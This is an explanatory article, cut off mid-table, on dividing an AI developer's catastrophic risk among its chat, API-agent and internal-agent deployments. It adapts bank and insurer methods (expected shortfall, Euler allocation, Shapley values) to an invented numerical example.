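# How an AI developer's catastrophic risk can be divided among its products and deployments

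## What it means to divide a developer's catastrophic risk

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and puts them to use. One model often serves several purposes. The public talks to it in a chat product, other companies build their own software on it through a programming interface (API), and the developer's own staff use it, sometimes as an agent, a program that writes code or runs experiments with little supervision. Any of these uses could cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid or the release of an engineered pathogen.

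Allocating catastrophic risk means estimating a developer's total risk, which is the harm all its activities could cause together, and dividing it among those activities so that the parts add up to the total. Banks and insurers have long divided their possible losses this way, but as far as outsiders can tell, AI developers have not. Researchers have proposed methods, and some developers publish company-wide risk reports, but none appears to publish a numerical division of catastrophic risk among its products.

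*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or worsens, combined with the severity of their outcomes. This includes harm to society at large as well as to the developer. A bank, by contrast, sets money aside for losses that it will bear itself. If a developer's model helps someone poison a city's water supply, most of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the developer.

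### An invented developer

For example, suppose a developer has three units that run on the same model: a chat product, agents that customers run through the API, and agents that work inside the company. In any year, at most one of four failures happens. Each unit can fail alone, or a flaw in the shared model can make all three fail together. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What happens in the year | Chance | Total loss ($bn) | Chat | API agents | Internal agents | Chance × total loss |
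|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat fails alone | 0.4% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| API agents fail alone | 0.3% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Internal agents fail alone | 0.1% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Flaw in the shared model | 0.1% | 200 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0.20 |
| No catastrophe | 99.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected loss per year** | | | **0.08** | **0.16** | **0.11** | **0.35** |

### Measuring the total

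Before dividing its risk, the developer has to turn this table into a single number. A rule for doing this is called a risk measure, and the choice of rule matters a lot.

The simplest measure of the risk is the probability of a catastrophe, here 0.9% a year. This measure treats a loss of 10 billion the same as a loss of 200 billion. It is also awkward to divide. Chat has a 0.5% chance of being involved in a catastrophe, the API agents 0.4% and the internal agents 0.2%. These add up to 1.1% rather than 0.9% because the shared flaw is counted three times.

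Expected harm takes the size of a catastrophe into account. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, defines AI risk as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm times its probability. For the invented developer, the sum is 0.35 billion dollars a year. The shared flaw contributes 0.20 billion of this, more than half, although it accounts for only a ninth of the chance that anything goes wrong. Because averages add, the total divides unambiguously into 0.08 billion for chat, 0.16 billion for the API agents and 0.11 billion for the internal agents. Chat is the unit most often involved in a catastrophe but has the smallest expected harm.

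The developer would lose nothing in 991 years out of 1,000 and 200 billion in one of the other nine. Averaging the losses to 0.35 billion a year makes them look like a running cost, so someone who worries about catastrophe will want a measure of the bad years themselves.

Value at risk is the amount that a loss has a stated probability of not exceeding. In the notation of *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), the value at risk of a loss L at level α is the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α. At the 99% level, the invented developer's value at risk is zero, because the chance of any loss is only 0.9% and so more than 99% of years have no loss. It would still be zero if the shared flaw cost 2,000 billion instead of 200 billion.

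Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put the difficulty as a matter of which question one asks. Value at risk answers the question of what the *minimum* loss is in the worst 1% of cases. They thought it more natural to ask for the average loss in those cases, and this is expected shortfall. Formally it is the average of the value at risk over all levels above α:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1.

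For the invented developer, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.9% that bring a loss and another 0.1% without one. The average loss over those years is 0.35 billion / 0.01, or 35 billion. In the worst 0.2% of years, either the shared flaw strikes or the internal agents fail alone, with equal probability, and the average loss is 125 billion.

The exact wording of the definition matters when losses can take only a few values, as they do here. A common shortcut averages all losses at or above the value at risk. Here the value at risk is zero, so that average includes every year and comes to 0.35 billion, a hundredth of the correct figure. Acerbi and Tasche worded their definition to hold for such distributions too.

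They also objected that the value at risk of a whole can exceed the sum of the values at risk of its parts. At the 99.4% level, the invented developer's chat unit has a value at risk of zero because it is free of losses in 99.5% of years. The other two units are free of losses even more often, so their values at risk are also zero. The developer as a whole is free of losses in only 99.1% of years, and its value at risk is 10 billion. Each unit's manager could truthfully report no risk while the company carried some. Expected shortfall, by contrast, is sub-additive, which means that the risk of the whole is at most the sum of the risks of the parts.

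### Choosing the parts

A developer could divide its total risk among products, models, teams, single deployments or kinds of harm, and existing proposals use different units. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would divide it among capabilities, such as skill at coding. Banerjee and Raju split it among datasets, hardware and models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) divides it among deployments, and scores each one by multiplying the model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the system acts and one for how many users and other systems it can reach. The reach factor has a minimum for very capable models, so that a model locked in a test environment does not count as harmless. This is a sensible precaution for models a developer keeps to itself. However, the scores do not measure an amount of harm,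 so adding them up would not give the developer's total risk.

A developer can divide its risk in more than one way at once. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) describes a bank with several business units, each exposed to several types of event. The method assigns capital to each combination of unit and event type, and a unit's share is the sum of its amounts across event types. An AI developer could do the same with its products as the units and cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems as the event types.

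How the loss is divided depends on the choice of unit. If the invented developer made the model its unit, the shared flaw would belong to that one unit and nothing would be left to divide, but the people who run the chat product would learn nothing about their part of the risk. If it added the team that trained the model as a fourth unit, it could reasonably assign that team the whole 0.20 billion of expected loss from the flaw. The table above assigns the loss to the units through which the harm occurs, a convention that suits decisions about products.

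### Stand-alone risk and incremental contribution

There are two obvious ways to measure one unit's risk. Its stand-alone risk is the risk it would pose if it were the developer's only activity. Its incremental contribution is how much total risk would fall if the developer removed it and kept the rest.

Take the API agents, and measure risk by expected shortfall in the worst 0.2% of years. On their own they would lose 100 billion from the shared flaw in half of those years and 20 billion in the other half, an average of 60. Now remove them from the company. The shared flaw then costs 100 billion instead of 200, the internal agents' own failure still costs 50, and the average drops from 125 to 75. So the API agents have a stand-alone risk of 60 billion and an incremental contribution of 50. (This assumes that the flaw would strike the remaining units just as hard, and that customers who lose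 the API do not simply move to chat.)

Neither figure gives an allocation, because neither adds up to the total. Over the three units, stand-alone risks sum to 140 billion and incremental contributions to 115 billion, while the total is 125 billion. The first sum is too high because the units do not all have their worst years together. The shortfall in the second reflects a general result. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) states, from Tasche's earlier work, that incremental contributions never add up to more than the total when the risk measure is smooth, sub-additive and proportional to the size of the business. Incremental contributions can be scaled up to match the total, but Tasche warns that the scaled figures may no longer show correctly which unit is worth expanding. Euler contributions and Shapley values both add up to the total without scaling.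 A unit's Euler contribution depends on how fast total risk grows as the unit grows slightly, and its Shapley value is its average incremental contribution over every order of adding the units.

Tasche calls the with-and-without figure the "marginal" contribution. In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually means the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose, so "incremental" is the clearer word here.

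### What a division is for

Banks usually divide economic capital, the buffer they estimate they need against large losses. Tasche lists three uses for dividing it: finding concentrations of risk, setting prices that reflect risk, and choosing a better mix of business. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote in *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) that economic capital figures had become an accepted input to decisions at various levels of a bank. It reported that banks first used the figures to compare units with one another and later to judge whether their capital was adequate in absolute terms. Judging adequacy is much more demanding, because if every estimate is ten times too low, the ranking of units does not change but the bank may wrongly conclude that it has enough capital.

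For an AI developer the decisions would be somewhat different, and they do not all need the same number.

- **Limits.** Management caps each unit's risk. The caps protect the company only if units that all stay within them cannot together exceed the limit on the whole.
- **Charges.** Each team pays for its share of the risk out of its budget, so that a risky product looks as expensive as it is. Here the parts must add up. Charging by incremental contribution would leave 10 of the invented developer's 125 billion with nobody, and charging by stand-alone risk would bill 15 billion too much.
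- **Launch or withdrawal.** The relevant figure is the incremental contribution, since the question is what changes if the product goes. It still has to be set against the product's benefits.
- **Safety spending.** What counts is how much risk a measure removes for its cost. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, imagine a technique that makes dangerous help 10% harder to extract for 500,000 dollars, and a company choosing from a menu of such measures until the risk is acceptable.

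A division of risk can mislead people who use it to decide spending. Suppose the invented developer can, for the same price, either halve the chance of the shared flaw or rule out one unit's separate failure. Halving the chance of the flaw saves the most, 0.10 billion a year in expected loss. But the chat manager would see only 0.02 of that saving, against 0.04 from ruling out chat's own failure. The managers of the API agents (0.05 against 0.06) and the internal agents (0.03 against 0.05) would also see a larger saving from ruling out their own unit's failure. All three would read their own shares correctly and still vote for the wrong project, so somebody has to compare each project's total saving across all the units.

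### Allocation, cause, blame and liability

A share of risk does not establish who or what causes the harm. Banerjee and Raju call their split "operational" and do not claim that its parts are causally independent or can be identified from a system's behaviour. Where datasets, hardware and models interact, the rating procedure determines which component the result is attributed to.

Causal shares do not have to add up to 100%. Epidemiologists ask what fraction of a disease would disappear if a population were free of one risk factor, and the fractions for several factors can add up to more than the whole. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, explains why, using heart disease as an example. Some cases arise from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, and each such case counts towards all three factors. A catastrophe that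 needed both a flaw in the model and a lapse in monitoring would likewise count fully towards both, because preventing either would have prevented all of it. To deal with this, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives weights to combinations of causes, and those weights sum to 100%. The row for the shared flaw in the invented developer's table works in much the same way.

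Responsibility and blame also differ from allocation. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In an election won 11–0, five votes must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6, and the degrees add up to nearly 2. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Blame depends on what people knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one of the rifles has live bullets, one marksman is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

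Chockler and Halpern admit that even this is not yet a moral verdict, because it leaves out intentions and the alternatives that were available. The chat team in the example carries 40 billion of the loss from the shared flaw, though it may have had no part in training the model and no way to find the flaw.

Legal responsibility raises further questions. Chockler and Halpern note that when a doctor's treatment kills a patient, the legal argument may depend on what the doctor should have known, regardless of what he actually knew. Lawyers also have their own tests of causation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares the structural definition with one of these, Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. An internal allocation of risk doesn't settle these questions, and in most lawsuits the defendant would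 be the company, whatever share of the risk it had assigned to chat.

### Why money is a poor unit

The invented losses are in dollars because dollars are easy to add. But dollars measure deaths poorly and irreversible harm even worse, and an outcome that leaves nobody to compensate has no sensible dollar value. Comparing a pandemic with a wave of bank fraud in dollars requires someone to decide how much a life is worth, and a modest change in that figure can reverse the ranking of the units.

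Caputo and colleagues allow harm to be measured in lives, economic damage or other units. They doubt that every harm can be measured this way, because the severity of losing control over an AI system is very hard to estimate and damage to fundamental rights seems to them qualitative by nature. Campos and colleagues suggest economic thresholds for cyber risks and casualty thresholds for biological ones. Separate units represent these harms more faithfully than a single unit would, but they leave the developer without a single total. With one table for economic damage and another for deaths, chat might have the largest share in the first and the internal agents in the second, and management would have to decide which table matters more.

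## How banks divide capital among business units

Banks do not have to compare lives with dollars, because the losses they divide are their own and are already measured in money. A bank expects some of its loans to fail every year and covers those ordinary losses out of the interest it charges. It also holds capital, which is money from its owners that it does not have to repay, for the rare year when losses are far worse. If losses use up the capital, the bank is insolvent.

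Banks set their economic capital so that they would stay solvent over a fixed period with a chosen probability, and they usually choose that probability with a credit rating in mind. Regulators also impose a minimum, and the bank holds whichever amount is larger. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* gives 99.9% as an example of the regulator's confidence level and 99.95% as an example of the bank's. With value at risk as the measure, a 99.95% level means that losses would exceed the capital in one year out of 2,000.

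A bank's owners expect a return on its capital, so a unit that ties up more capital costs the bank more. If the bank doesn't charge for capital, a trading desk that earns a steady profit but could lose a fortune once in a century looks like an excellent business. The Basel Committee noted that some firms doubted the value of reducing all risks to a single number, while others wanted a common measure so that they could compare activities as different as insurance and trading.

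Chong, Feng and Jin, in *Holistic principle for risk aggregation and capital allocation*, describe common practice as two steps. The firm first calculates the capital each business line would need alone and combines these amounts into a total, then divides that total among the lines. The total is normally smaller than the sum of the stand-alone amounts, and Denault, in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, treats allocation as the problem of sharing this saving fairly. For the invented developer, measured over the worst 0.2% of years, the stand-alone amounts sum to 140 billion dollars and the total is 125 billion, so the saving is 15 billion.

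### Euler's theorem

The most common method in the research literature requires a risk measure that doubles when every position doubles. Value at risk and expected shortfall both have this property, called homogeneity of degree 1.

Let L₁, …, Lₙ be the losses of the n units, and imagine changing the size of each unit i by a factor uᵢ. The total loss becomes u₁L₁ + … + uₙLₙ. Write f(u) for the risk of that total. Homogeneity says that, for every positive t,

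f(tu) = t f(u).

Now differentiate both sides with respect to t. The right-hand side gives f(u), and the chain rule turns the left-hand side into a sum:

u₁ ∂f/∂u₁(tu) + … + uₙ ∂f/∂uₙ(tu) = f(u).

Finally, set t and all the uᵢ to 1, which is the company at its present size. The slopes ∂f/∂uᵢ then add up to the total risk. This is Euler's theorem, and each slope is the Euler contribution of one unit. In symbols, if ρ is the risk measure and L the total loss, the contribution of unit i is

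ρ(Lᵢ | L) = dρ(L + hLᵢ)/dh at h = 0.

If the measure is expected shortfall in the worst 0.2% of years, the invented developer's internal agents contribute 55 billion. The shared flaw occurs in half of those years and costs 200 billion, and the internal agents' own failure occurs in the other half and costs 50 billion, so the average loss is 125 billion. If the internal agents grew by 1%, the two losses would rise to 200.6 billion and 50.5 billion, and the average would rise to 125.55 billion. Dividing that increase of 0.55 billion by the 1% growth gives the contribution of 55 billion.

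With expected shortfall there is a quicker way to the same answer. A unit's Euler contribution is its average loss in the outcomes where the whole company does worst:

ES_α(Lᵢ | L) = E[Lᵢ | L ≥ VaR_α(L)].

This is because when one unit grows slightly, its losses rise in all the company's worst years, which accounts for the average in the formula. Its growth may also move some years into the worst group and others out of it, but the years that change places have almost the same total loss, so the exchange makes no difference for small changes. Tasche (2006) shows in *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework* that the effect of the exchange cancels exactly in a model of a loan portfolio.

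The formula assumes that total losses vary continuously, but the invented developer's losses take only five values. One therefore has to average over exactly the worst 0.2% of years, and even that can fail when two kinds of failure cost the same. Suppose the API agents' own failure cost 50 billion instead of 20, the same as the internal agents' own failure. The shared flaw would fill half of the worst 0.2% of years, and either of these failures could fill the other half. If the internal agents grew a little, their own failure would become the more costly of the two and fill that half, whereas if they shrank a little, the API agents' failure would. The slope of the average loss with respect to the internal agents' size would be 55 if they grew and 30 if they shrank, so they would have no single Euler contribution.

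Where the slopes exist, the method can also divide capital by unit and type of event at once. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* shows that dividing capital among the units first, and then among the types of event within each unit, gives the same answer as calculating every combination's share directly.

### Which units to expand

A manager could make the shares add up to the total by dividing it equally, so adding up is not enough reason to choose a method. Tasche argues for Euler contributions on the ground that a bank can use them to identify correctly which units to expand.

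Banks compare units by their return on risk-adjusted capital, which is expected profit divided by capital. A unit's capital is its share of the bank's total. If a unit's return is higher than the bank's overall return, expanding that unit slightly should raise the bank's return. Tasche proved that if total risk changes smoothly with the size of the units, Euler contributions are the only shares that guarantee this whatever the units' expected profits are.

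Part of the proof takes only a few lines. Let μ and ρ be the bank's expected profit and capital, and let μᵢ and ρᵢ be the unit's expected profit and Euler contribution. If the unit grows by a small fraction h, the bank's return becomes (μ + hμᵢ)/ρ(L + hLᵢ). The slope of this expression at h = 0 is

(μᵢρ − μρᵢ)/ρ²,

which is positive exactly when μᵢ/ρᵢ is greater than μ/ρ.

Shares calculated in other ways can mislead management about which units to expand. Suppose the invented developer expects a profit of 5 billion a year, including 2.1 billion from its internal agents' work. The company earns 4% on its 125 billion of tail risk. The internal agents earn 3.8% on their Euler contribution of 55 billion, slightly below the company's average. Scaling up incremental contributions to match the total would instead give the internal agents a share of about 49 billion and a return of 4.3%, so management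 would want to expand them. But if they grew by 10%, profit would rise to 5.21 billion and risk to 130.5 billion, and the company's return would fall just below 4%.

The signal holds only for small changes. In an example from Tasche, a bank with two loan portfolios earns its highest return when the first makes up about 70% of the business. At that point both portfolios earn the same return as the whole bank, so moving money between them gains nothing. A manager who kept expanding the portfolio that initially earned more would go past this point and lower the bank's return.

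The bank also has to use the same risk measure for the whole and for the parts. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) compares mixtures of two risky assets. The best mixture contains 30% of the first asset under value at risk and 70% under expected shortfall. When Holden measured the bank's total risk by value at risk but divided the capital in proportion to expected-shortfall contributions, equalizing the two assets' returns left the portfolio far from its best mixture. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its board limited the probability of a catastrophe while its finance department charged teams by expected shortfall.

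The argument has a more basic problem when applied to an AI developer. A bank's return on risk compares its profit with its own potential losses, but a developer's would compare its profit with harm that falls mostly on other people. A very profitable product could therefore earn a high return on risk even if the public would rather not have it. The calculation would be useful to a regulator or a conscientious board only if the numerator included benefits to society as well as the company's profit, and those benefits are as hard to estimate as the harms.

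### Kalkbrener's axioms

Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, reached Euler contributions by another route, starting from the properties an allocation should have. It should be linear, so that if two units merge, their combined charge equals the sum of their separate charges. It should reward diversification by never charging a unit more than its stand-alone risk. It should also meet a more technical condition, continuity, so that a slight change in the rest of the bank doesn't make a unit's charge jump. Kalkbrener proved that the main axioms can hold only if the risk measure is sub-additive and homogeneous, and that only the Euler allocation satisfies all the axioms. Denault also derived this allocation, using game theory, as a case of Aumann-Shapley allocation.

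The limit on charges makes sense because a unit charged more than its stand-alone risk would do better to leave the bank. Under expected shortfall, Euler contributions stay within this limit because a unit's average loss in the bank's worst years cannot exceed its average loss in its own worst years. In the invented developer's worst 0.2% of years, the chat product contributes 20 billion, compared with a stand-alone risk of 25 billion, and the API agents contribute 50 billion, compared with 60 billion. The internal agents contribute 55 billion, exactly their stand-alone risk, because their own worst years are also the company's. Diversification therefore saves 5 billion for chat, 10 billion for the API agents and nothing for the internal agents, a total of 15 billion.

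Value at risk breaks the rule that no unit should be assigned more than its stand-alone risk. *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* gives the example of a loan so safe that its own value at risk is zero. A bank with enough such loans can be almost sure that some will fail, so the portfolio's value at risk is positive, and some loans must be assigned more than zero. The invented developer has a similar problem at the 99.4% level, where total value at risk is 10 billion but each unit's own is zero. The Euler method assigns all 10 billion to chat, because a loss of exactly 10 billion occurs only when chat fails alone. It assigns nothing to the API agents and the internal agents, although they account for most of the loss from the shared flaw.

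In a starker example from Holden, two independent assets each have a 0.75% chance of a loss, and the first would lose 200 and the second 100. The pair's value at risk at the 99% level is 100, and the Euler method assigns all of it to the second asset. The first asset is assigned nothing, even though it could lose twice as much with the same probability, because a small change in its size does not change the value at risk.

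Kalkbrener, Lotter and Overbeck, in *Sensible and efficient capital allocation for credit portfolios*, tested allocation by value at risk on a sample portfolio and found problems. Holden notes that in their results an asset's charge could exceed the most the bank could lose on it. He attributes this to a shortcut, their use of covariances, which are easier to calculate than Euler contributions to value at risk. A covariance measures how closely a unit's losses move with the total. Dividing the invented developer's 125 billion in proportion to covariances would charge the API agents 60.1 billion, slightly more than the 60 billion they would risk alone.

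Even with expected shortfall, a unit's Euler contribution can rise because another unit shrinks, which managers may find unfair. Suppose the invented developer cut its internal agents to 30% of their present size. Their own failure would then cost 15 billion, less than the API agents' 20 billion, and the API agents' failure would replace it in the worst 0.2% of years. The API agents' contribution would rise from 50 to 60 billion although nothing about them had changed. Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2022) proved that only dividing risk according to average losses rules out such increases while keeping certain other reasonable properties. Tasche mentions a related complaint from Schwaiger, who argued in 2006 that Euler allocation does not fit large institutions in which separate departments manage their own risks.

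### The choice of confidence level

How the invented developer's risk is divided depends heavily on the confidence level of the risk measure. The table shows Euler contributions to expected shortfall at three confidence levels, in billions of dollars.

| Confidence level | Total | Chat | API agents | Internal agents | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 | 8 | 16 | 11 | API agents |
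| 99.8% | 125 | 20 | 50 | 55 | Internal agents |
| 99.9% | 200 | 40 | 100 | 60 | API agents |

At 99%, the tail includes every failure, so the shares are the expected yearly losses multiplied by 100. At 99.8%, the tail includes only the shared flaw and the internal agents' own failure, and both cause large losses through the internal agents. At 99.9%, it includes only the shared flaw, and half of the damage from that flaw comes through the API agents.

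The largest contributor therefore changes twice, although the products and their dangers stay the same. The internal agents are the largest contributor only between about 99.75% and 99.82%. A manager who wanted to spare them the largest charge could argue for 99.7% or 99.9%, and either level would seem cautious.

The confidence level also determines which safety work appears worthwhile. At 99.8%, ruling out the internal agents' own failure would lower expected shortfall from 125 to 110 billion, because the API agents' failure, at 20 billion, would replace it in the tail. At 99.9%, expected shortfall would not change, because the internal agents' own failure is already outside the tail.

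Banks can base their choice of level roughly on the credit rating they want. A rating reflects how likely a company is to repay its creditors, but an AI developer can be able to repay them while exposing the public to a large risk, so its board or a regulator would have to pick a level on other grounds. It would be sensible to pick the level before anyone calculates the shares, and to publish the shares at several levels so that readers can see how much they depend on the choice.

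Tasche proposes a diversification index that a bank could use to detect concentrations of risk. The index is the total risk divided by the sum of the stand-alone risks, and a value near 1 suggests that the units' losses rise and fall together. For the invented developer, the index is 0.89 at the 99.8% level. At 99.9% it is correctly 1, because one flaw hits all three units. Tasche shows more generally that when a single common factor drives all losses, each unit's contribution equals its stand-alone risk. But the index is also 1 at the 99% level, where most failures hit only one unit. Catastrophes are so rare here that all of a unit's losses fall within the worst 1% of years, so the index cannot distinguish shared failures from separate ones at that level.

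The same paper by Tasche suggests that modest diversification reduces risk only slightly when most of the business depends on one factor. In his example, a tenth of a bank's lending goes to a separate sector whose performance is independent of the rest. Value at risk at 99.9% is 34.7% of the portfolio, compared with 37.4% if the same factor drove both sectors.

### Simulating the worst years

One can calculate the shares by hand when there are only five possible outcomes, but a bank with thousands of loans has to estimate them by simulation. A computer draws a loss for every unit in an imaginary year, using the bank's assumptions about how likely losses are and how much they tend to occur together, and repeats this many times. It then sorts the years by total loss, keeps the worst ones and averages each unit's losses over those years.

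Only 20 of 10,000 simulated years fall in the worst 0.2%, so almost all of the computation is wasted. For the invented developer, the shared flaw should strike in ten of those years on average, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising. With 7 such years, and the expected ten failures of the internal agents alone, the simulation would assign 38 billion to the API agents and 46 billion to the internal agents. With 13, it would assign 65 billion and 56.5 billion. The correct figures are 50 billion and 55 billion, so luck can determine which unit appears riskiest. Simulating a million years would reduce the typical error in the number of years with the shared flaw to about 3%.

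Euler contributions are even harder to estimate for value at risk, because each one is a unit's average loss in years when the bank's total loss exactly equals the value at risk. If losses vary continuously, almost no simulated year meets that condition, so the bank has to average over years that come close. Tasche cites research by Yamai and Yoshiba that found estimates of Euler contributions very volatile for both measures.

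Importance sampling gives a more accurate estimate from the same amount of computing. The bank simulates a world in which disasters are more common, then gives each one less weight to compensate. For example, it could let the shared flaw strike in 10% of years instead of 0.1%, and count each such year as a hundredth of a year. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* reaches the tail in stages, moving the simulation from ordinary years through increasingly bad ones. Kalkbrener, Kennedy and Popp combine importance sampling with approximate formulas in *Efficient calculation of expected shortfall contributions in large credit portfolios*.

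Holden compares three methods on a portfolio of 90 assets at the 99% level. Ordinary simulation drew a million outcomes and used about 3,200. For one asset, it estimated a contribution of 0.038 with a standard deviation of 0.018, almost half of the estimate. Importance sampling produced about 40,000 usable outcomes from a million draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo holds the total loss fixed at the value at risk and repeatedly shifts losses from one asset to another, so every draw is usable. It produced 100,000 outcomes with about a tenth of the computation.

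Holden concludes that the third method may be a hundred times more efficient than ordinary simulation, but the standard deviations he reports do not show a gain that large. For the same asset, importance sampling lowered the standard deviation only to 0.016, and the third method gave 0.027. He did not tune any of the methods, so better results may be possible.

These techniques reduce only sampling error. If the model assumes that the shared flaw has a 0.1% chance of occurring when the true chance is 1%, a better simulation will still give the wrong answer, though more precisely. Importance sampling also works best if the modeller already knows which scenarios lead to disaster. That is a fair assumption for loans that might default, but it is doubtful for a new kind of AI system.

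### Whether an AI product can be scaled

Euler's method requires estimating what would happen if a unit were 1% larger, which is usually easy for a bank. If it lends $101 million to a group of borrowers instead of $100 million, it loses 1% more whenever they default, and the chance of default hardly changes. Tasche calls it natural to assume that risk grows in proportion to size as long as the position is small compared with the market and the bank can easily sell it. But a bank that owns much of a market would push down the price by selling, so doubling its position could more than double its loss.

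It is unclear what "1% larger" means for an AI product. A developer could count users, tasks or agents running at once, but more use probably makes disasters more likely instead of making each one bigger. If every loss from the invented developer's internal agents grew by 10%, expected shortfall at 99.8% would rise by 5.5 billion. Expected shortfall would not rise if the agents' own failure became 10% more frequent and losses stayed the same size, because the worst 0.2% of years already consists entirely of that failure and the shared flaw.

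Some dangers do not depend on the amount of use. A model that can explain nine of the ten steps needed to make a pathogen may be fairly harmless, but may become very dangerous once it can explain the tenth. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is all or nothing, so a developer cannot do 1% more of it. A thief needs only one copy of the weights to run the model on as many computers as he can get.

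Suppose the 60 billion that the internal agents lose through the shared flaw came from such a theft, and that the harm would be the same however many agents the developer ran. Growing the internal agents by 1% would then add nothing to this part of the loss, and their slope at the 99.8% level would fall from 55 to 25 billion. The slopes of the three units would sum to 95 billion, leaving 30 of the 125 billion unassigned. The theorem would not apply in this case because it assumes that risk doubles when everything doubles.

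A unit's average loss in the company's worst years is a meaningful figure whether or not anyone can scale the unit. Because averages add, these figures still sum to the total, and in the theft example they are still 20, 50 and 55 billion. But they no longer show how a unit's growth would affect the total. Tasche stresses that his argument relies heavily on total profit and loss being a simple weighted sum of the units' results. An AI developer could therefore use the averages to report where its worst losses would occur, but it could not safely use them to decide which product to expand.

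For all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish weights, the developer needs the incremental contribution instead, and it needs to look beyond the current year. For investments that a bank cannot leave early, Holden recommends averaging the capital charge over the whole commitment, during which the rest of the bank will change. In his example, an investment returns 4.4% on its capital in the first year but should average about 5.1% over two years, because a better-matched investment may replace the one currently held alongside it. Publishing weights is a commitment with no end date. The developer would have to judge them in combination with products it has not yet designed, and it could not take the weights back if the combination proved too dangerous.

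## How insurers divide the risk of a shared catastrophe

An insurer either takes on a customer or doesn't, and one event can hit many of its customers at once. If it covers two hotels on the same stretch of coast, a single hurricane can damage both. The second hotel then adds more risk than it would if the first were somewhere else. But the same is true of the first hotel, so the insurer has to decide how to divide the extra risk between them.

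The actuary Mango worked through this problem for property insurance in *An Application of Game Theory* (1998). He wanted to set the risk load, the part of a premium beyond the average cost of claims that pays the insurer for the risk of a very bad year. His example has a large account X, a small account Y and six possible events. His 1997 version lists the losses. One event, with a 2% chance, costs X $25,000 and Y $200, while another, with a 3% chance, costs X $10,000 and Y $3,000.

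Mango compared two established methods of charging a new account for the risk it adds to existing accounts. One measures risk by the standard deviation of losses and the other by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. He scaled them so that both give a total load of 1,579 dollars. The table shows how each method divides that total, including two charges for Y that he does not print but that follow from his figures.

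| Measure | Order | X pays ($) | Y pays ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | X first, then Y | 1,462 | 117 |
| Standard deviation | Y first, then X | 1,376 | 203 |
| Variance | X first, then Y | 1,353 | 226 |
| Variance | Y first, then X | 1,553 | 26 |

When the charge is based on variance, Y pays almost nine times as much if it arrives second. Mango notes that the order could even determine whether the insurer accepts an account.

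The problem gets worse when the policies come up for renewal, because neither account is new. If the insurer prices each as if it were the last to arrive, it collects $85 too little under the standard deviation method and $200 too much under the variance method. The excess arises because X and Y each pay in full for their covariance, the part of the variance that comes from their losing money in the same events. Neither method is what Mango called "renewal additive", meaning that the renewal charges add up to the charge for the whole portfolio.

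### Averaging over every order

Mango solved this by averaging the charges over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation in a game, and a player's average is called its Shapley value. When risk is measured by variance, Y pays 126 dollars, the average of 26 and 226, and X pays 1,453, for a total of 1,579.

For a company with n units, let v(S) be the risk of a group S of units on its own. The Shapley value of unit i is

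φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of units in the group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The usual argument for the rule is that no other rule satisfies four axioms:

- The shares add up to the total.
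- Two units that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A unit that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the measure of risk is a weighted sum of two others, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares under each.

For variance, the formula reduces to an account's own variance plus its covariance with the rest of the portfolio, so an insurer with thousands of accounts does not have to work through every order in which they could be added. This splits each pair's covariance equally between the two accounts. Mango doubted that an equal split was fair when one account's losses are much larger than the other's. He suggested splitting the covariance from each event in proportion to the two losses. If account F loses 100 times as much as account E in every event, E would then bear about 1% of their covariance instead of half.

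His doubt looks weaker once one adds up the whole charge. If E's own variance is 1, F's is 10,000 and their covariance is 100, the equal split charges E 101 out of a total of 10,201. That is one part in 101, which is exactly E's share of the losses. Mango's alternative would charge E about 3, or 0.03% of the total.

### The invented developer

At the 99.8% level, the invented developer's total risk was 125 billion dollars, and the stand-alone risks were 25 billion for chat, 60 billion for the API agents and 55 billion for the internal agents. The Shapley value also requires the risk of each pair, which is 80 billion for chat and the API agents, 75 billion for chat and the internal agents, and 105 billion for the API and internal agents. The company could add the three units in six different orders.

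| Order | Chat adds ($bn) | API agents add ($bn) | Internal agents add ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, API, internal | 25 | 55 | 45 |
| Chat, internal, API | 25 | 50 | 50 |
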